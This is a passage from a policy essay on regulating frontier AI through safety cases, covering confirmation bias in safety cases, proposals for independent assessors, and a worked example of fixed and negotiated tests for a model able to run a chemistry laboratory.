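The main criticism is that people who set out to show that something is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "riddled with errors" and "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that had missed the key dangers, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees this kind of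 confirmation bias as a general problem with safety cases.

A company can mislead itself or its regulator without inventing any evidence, by counting only favorable test results. If a dangerous AI model has a 30% chance of looking safe in any one test, a developer that runs 30 tests can expect nine favorable results to put in its safety case, so the regulator needs to see the other 21 as well.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that companies only write safety cases after development is over. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter, clearer and focused on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

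Much depends on how well the regulator can find flaws in a safety case. ONR's inspectors can draw on decades of experience with reactors, but an AI regulator would often know less than the developer. It could partly compensate by requiring every safety case to address a fixed list of hazards, and by paying another team to argue that the model is dangerous.

### Two proposals for AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) proposes that the law first require developers to follow broad principles, such as making their models safe and secure. Regulators would watch closely how developers did this while urgently building their own expertise. As they learned more, they would probably replace some of the principles with specific rules, such as a required test protocol.

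Schuett and colleagues consider nine safety practices, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting flaws. For each, they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. The answers can differ between practices, so a regulator could set a firm deadline for reporting flaws long before it knew enough to specify a test for a new capability.

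The argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions seem reasonable for now, but acting on them gives developers most of the influence early on, when the regulator is weakest. The practices developers choose then are likely to become the rules later. If the regulator never gains enough expertise, the broad principles could stay in place indefinitely. A law could guard against this by requiring the regulator to propose a common test, or explain publicly why it can't, once it has reviewed, say, five models with a given capability.

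The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants to separate writing the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 from applying it. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the verdict, so no outside expert can catch mistakes.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another step would take more time and resources but thinks this is manageable, because the centres already work under contract to the department.

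Such an assessor would be well protected from pressure by developers but less so from pressure by the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be checking the work of an agency that belongs to their main customer. They could also apply a bad test correctly, and to catch that mistake they would need permission to question the test itself and to report objections to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee.

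### One model under a combined system

Suppose a company has built the first frontier model that can run an automated chemistry laboratory over the internet. Somebody who knows little chemistry might use it to make a nerve agent. An agency can block the model's release, and it uses both fixed and negotiated requirements.

The agency starts with minimum tests that apply to every frontier model. In one, outside testers make 3,000 attempts to get help with known kinds of weapon, and the model fails if more than ten succeed. The company can't bargain over these tests or make up for failing one by doing well on another. Banks can offset results in this way under the output floor, but the agency doesn't allow it because good protection against hackers would not help people attacked with a nerve agent.

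If keeping the minimum tests secret and up to date costs $10 million a year, and developers submit twelve models that year, each model's share is about $830,000, which is small compared with what a frontier model can earn. The bigger danger is that everyone treats the minimum as sufficient. A model that is dangerous only in the laboratory might pass all the minimum tests 95% of the time.

The company and the agency therefore agree on a supplementary test before the company knows how its model will perform. With its safeguards switched on, the model controls a real laboratory stocked with harmless substitutes that need the same steps as a nerve agent. It passes if it never completes the process in 300 attempts. As in the insulin trial with 300 patients, a model that would complete the process once in every 100 attempts has a 5% chance of passing this test, so its chance of passing both sets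 of tests falls from 95% to just under 5%.

However, the supplement would cost $6 million at $20,000 an attempt, and like the insulin trial, it would have about a one-in-four chance of failing a model that is ten times safer. A trial ten times larger would reduce both errors but cost $60 million. Delay may cost more than either trial. If agreement takes 70 days, as an FDA Pre-Submission often does, the delay would postpone about $960 million of revenue for a company that expects to earn $5 billion a year from the model. The company would lose some of that revenue permanently if customers went elsewhere. Starting the talks during training would save time, but neither side would yet know exactly what the model could do.

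The company also has the most influence here. It may know which chemicals its model handles badly and suggest those for the test. A separate assessor could choose the chemicals from a list the company hasn't seen, and agency staff who took no part in the talks could decide whether the model had passed.

The agreement also needs to say when the agency can reopen it. Amarin's case showed how much room for dispute there is in a phrase like "substantial scientific issue". The agency could limit itself to narrower grounds:

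- The assessor finds that the model can do something that both sides had assumed it couldn't.
- The company changes the model or the tools it can use.
- The company held back relevant results.

The agency would have to point to evidence that it didn't have when it signed, and an official who hadn't negotiated the agreement would decide within two weeks. The company still has to allow for the risk. If it sees a 10% chance of another 70-day delay, the expected delay is a week, on top of any new tests.

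A narrow list could require the agency to approve a model even when an unlisted danger has just come to light. Because the potential harm is so great, the agency should be able to stop the release anyway. The law could discourage it from using this power lightly by making it repay the company's testing costs whenever it blocks a release over an unlisted danger.

Ninety days after its decision, the agency publishes the design of the supplementary test, the pass mark, the result and its reasons, but leaves out the chemical steps. Rivals then get for free what the first company paid $6 million to work out. The agency could charge later applicants a share of that cost and pass the money to the first company. If three companies followed and all four split the cost equally, each would pay $1.5 million. Once the test had been used on several models, the agency could add a corrected version to the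 fixed minimum, much as the FDA writes special controls after approving the first device of a new type.

Ninety days may be too long if a rival develops the same ability within two months. The agency would then be negotiating a second agreement before any outsider had seen the first, and the rival might get an easier test. The agency could avoid this by giving the rival the first test's design in confidence, but then only the agency and the two companies could check that the tests were equally hard. The agency also has to choose the redactions itself, because the company could use them to remove any evidence that it had talked the agency into a lower pass mark.
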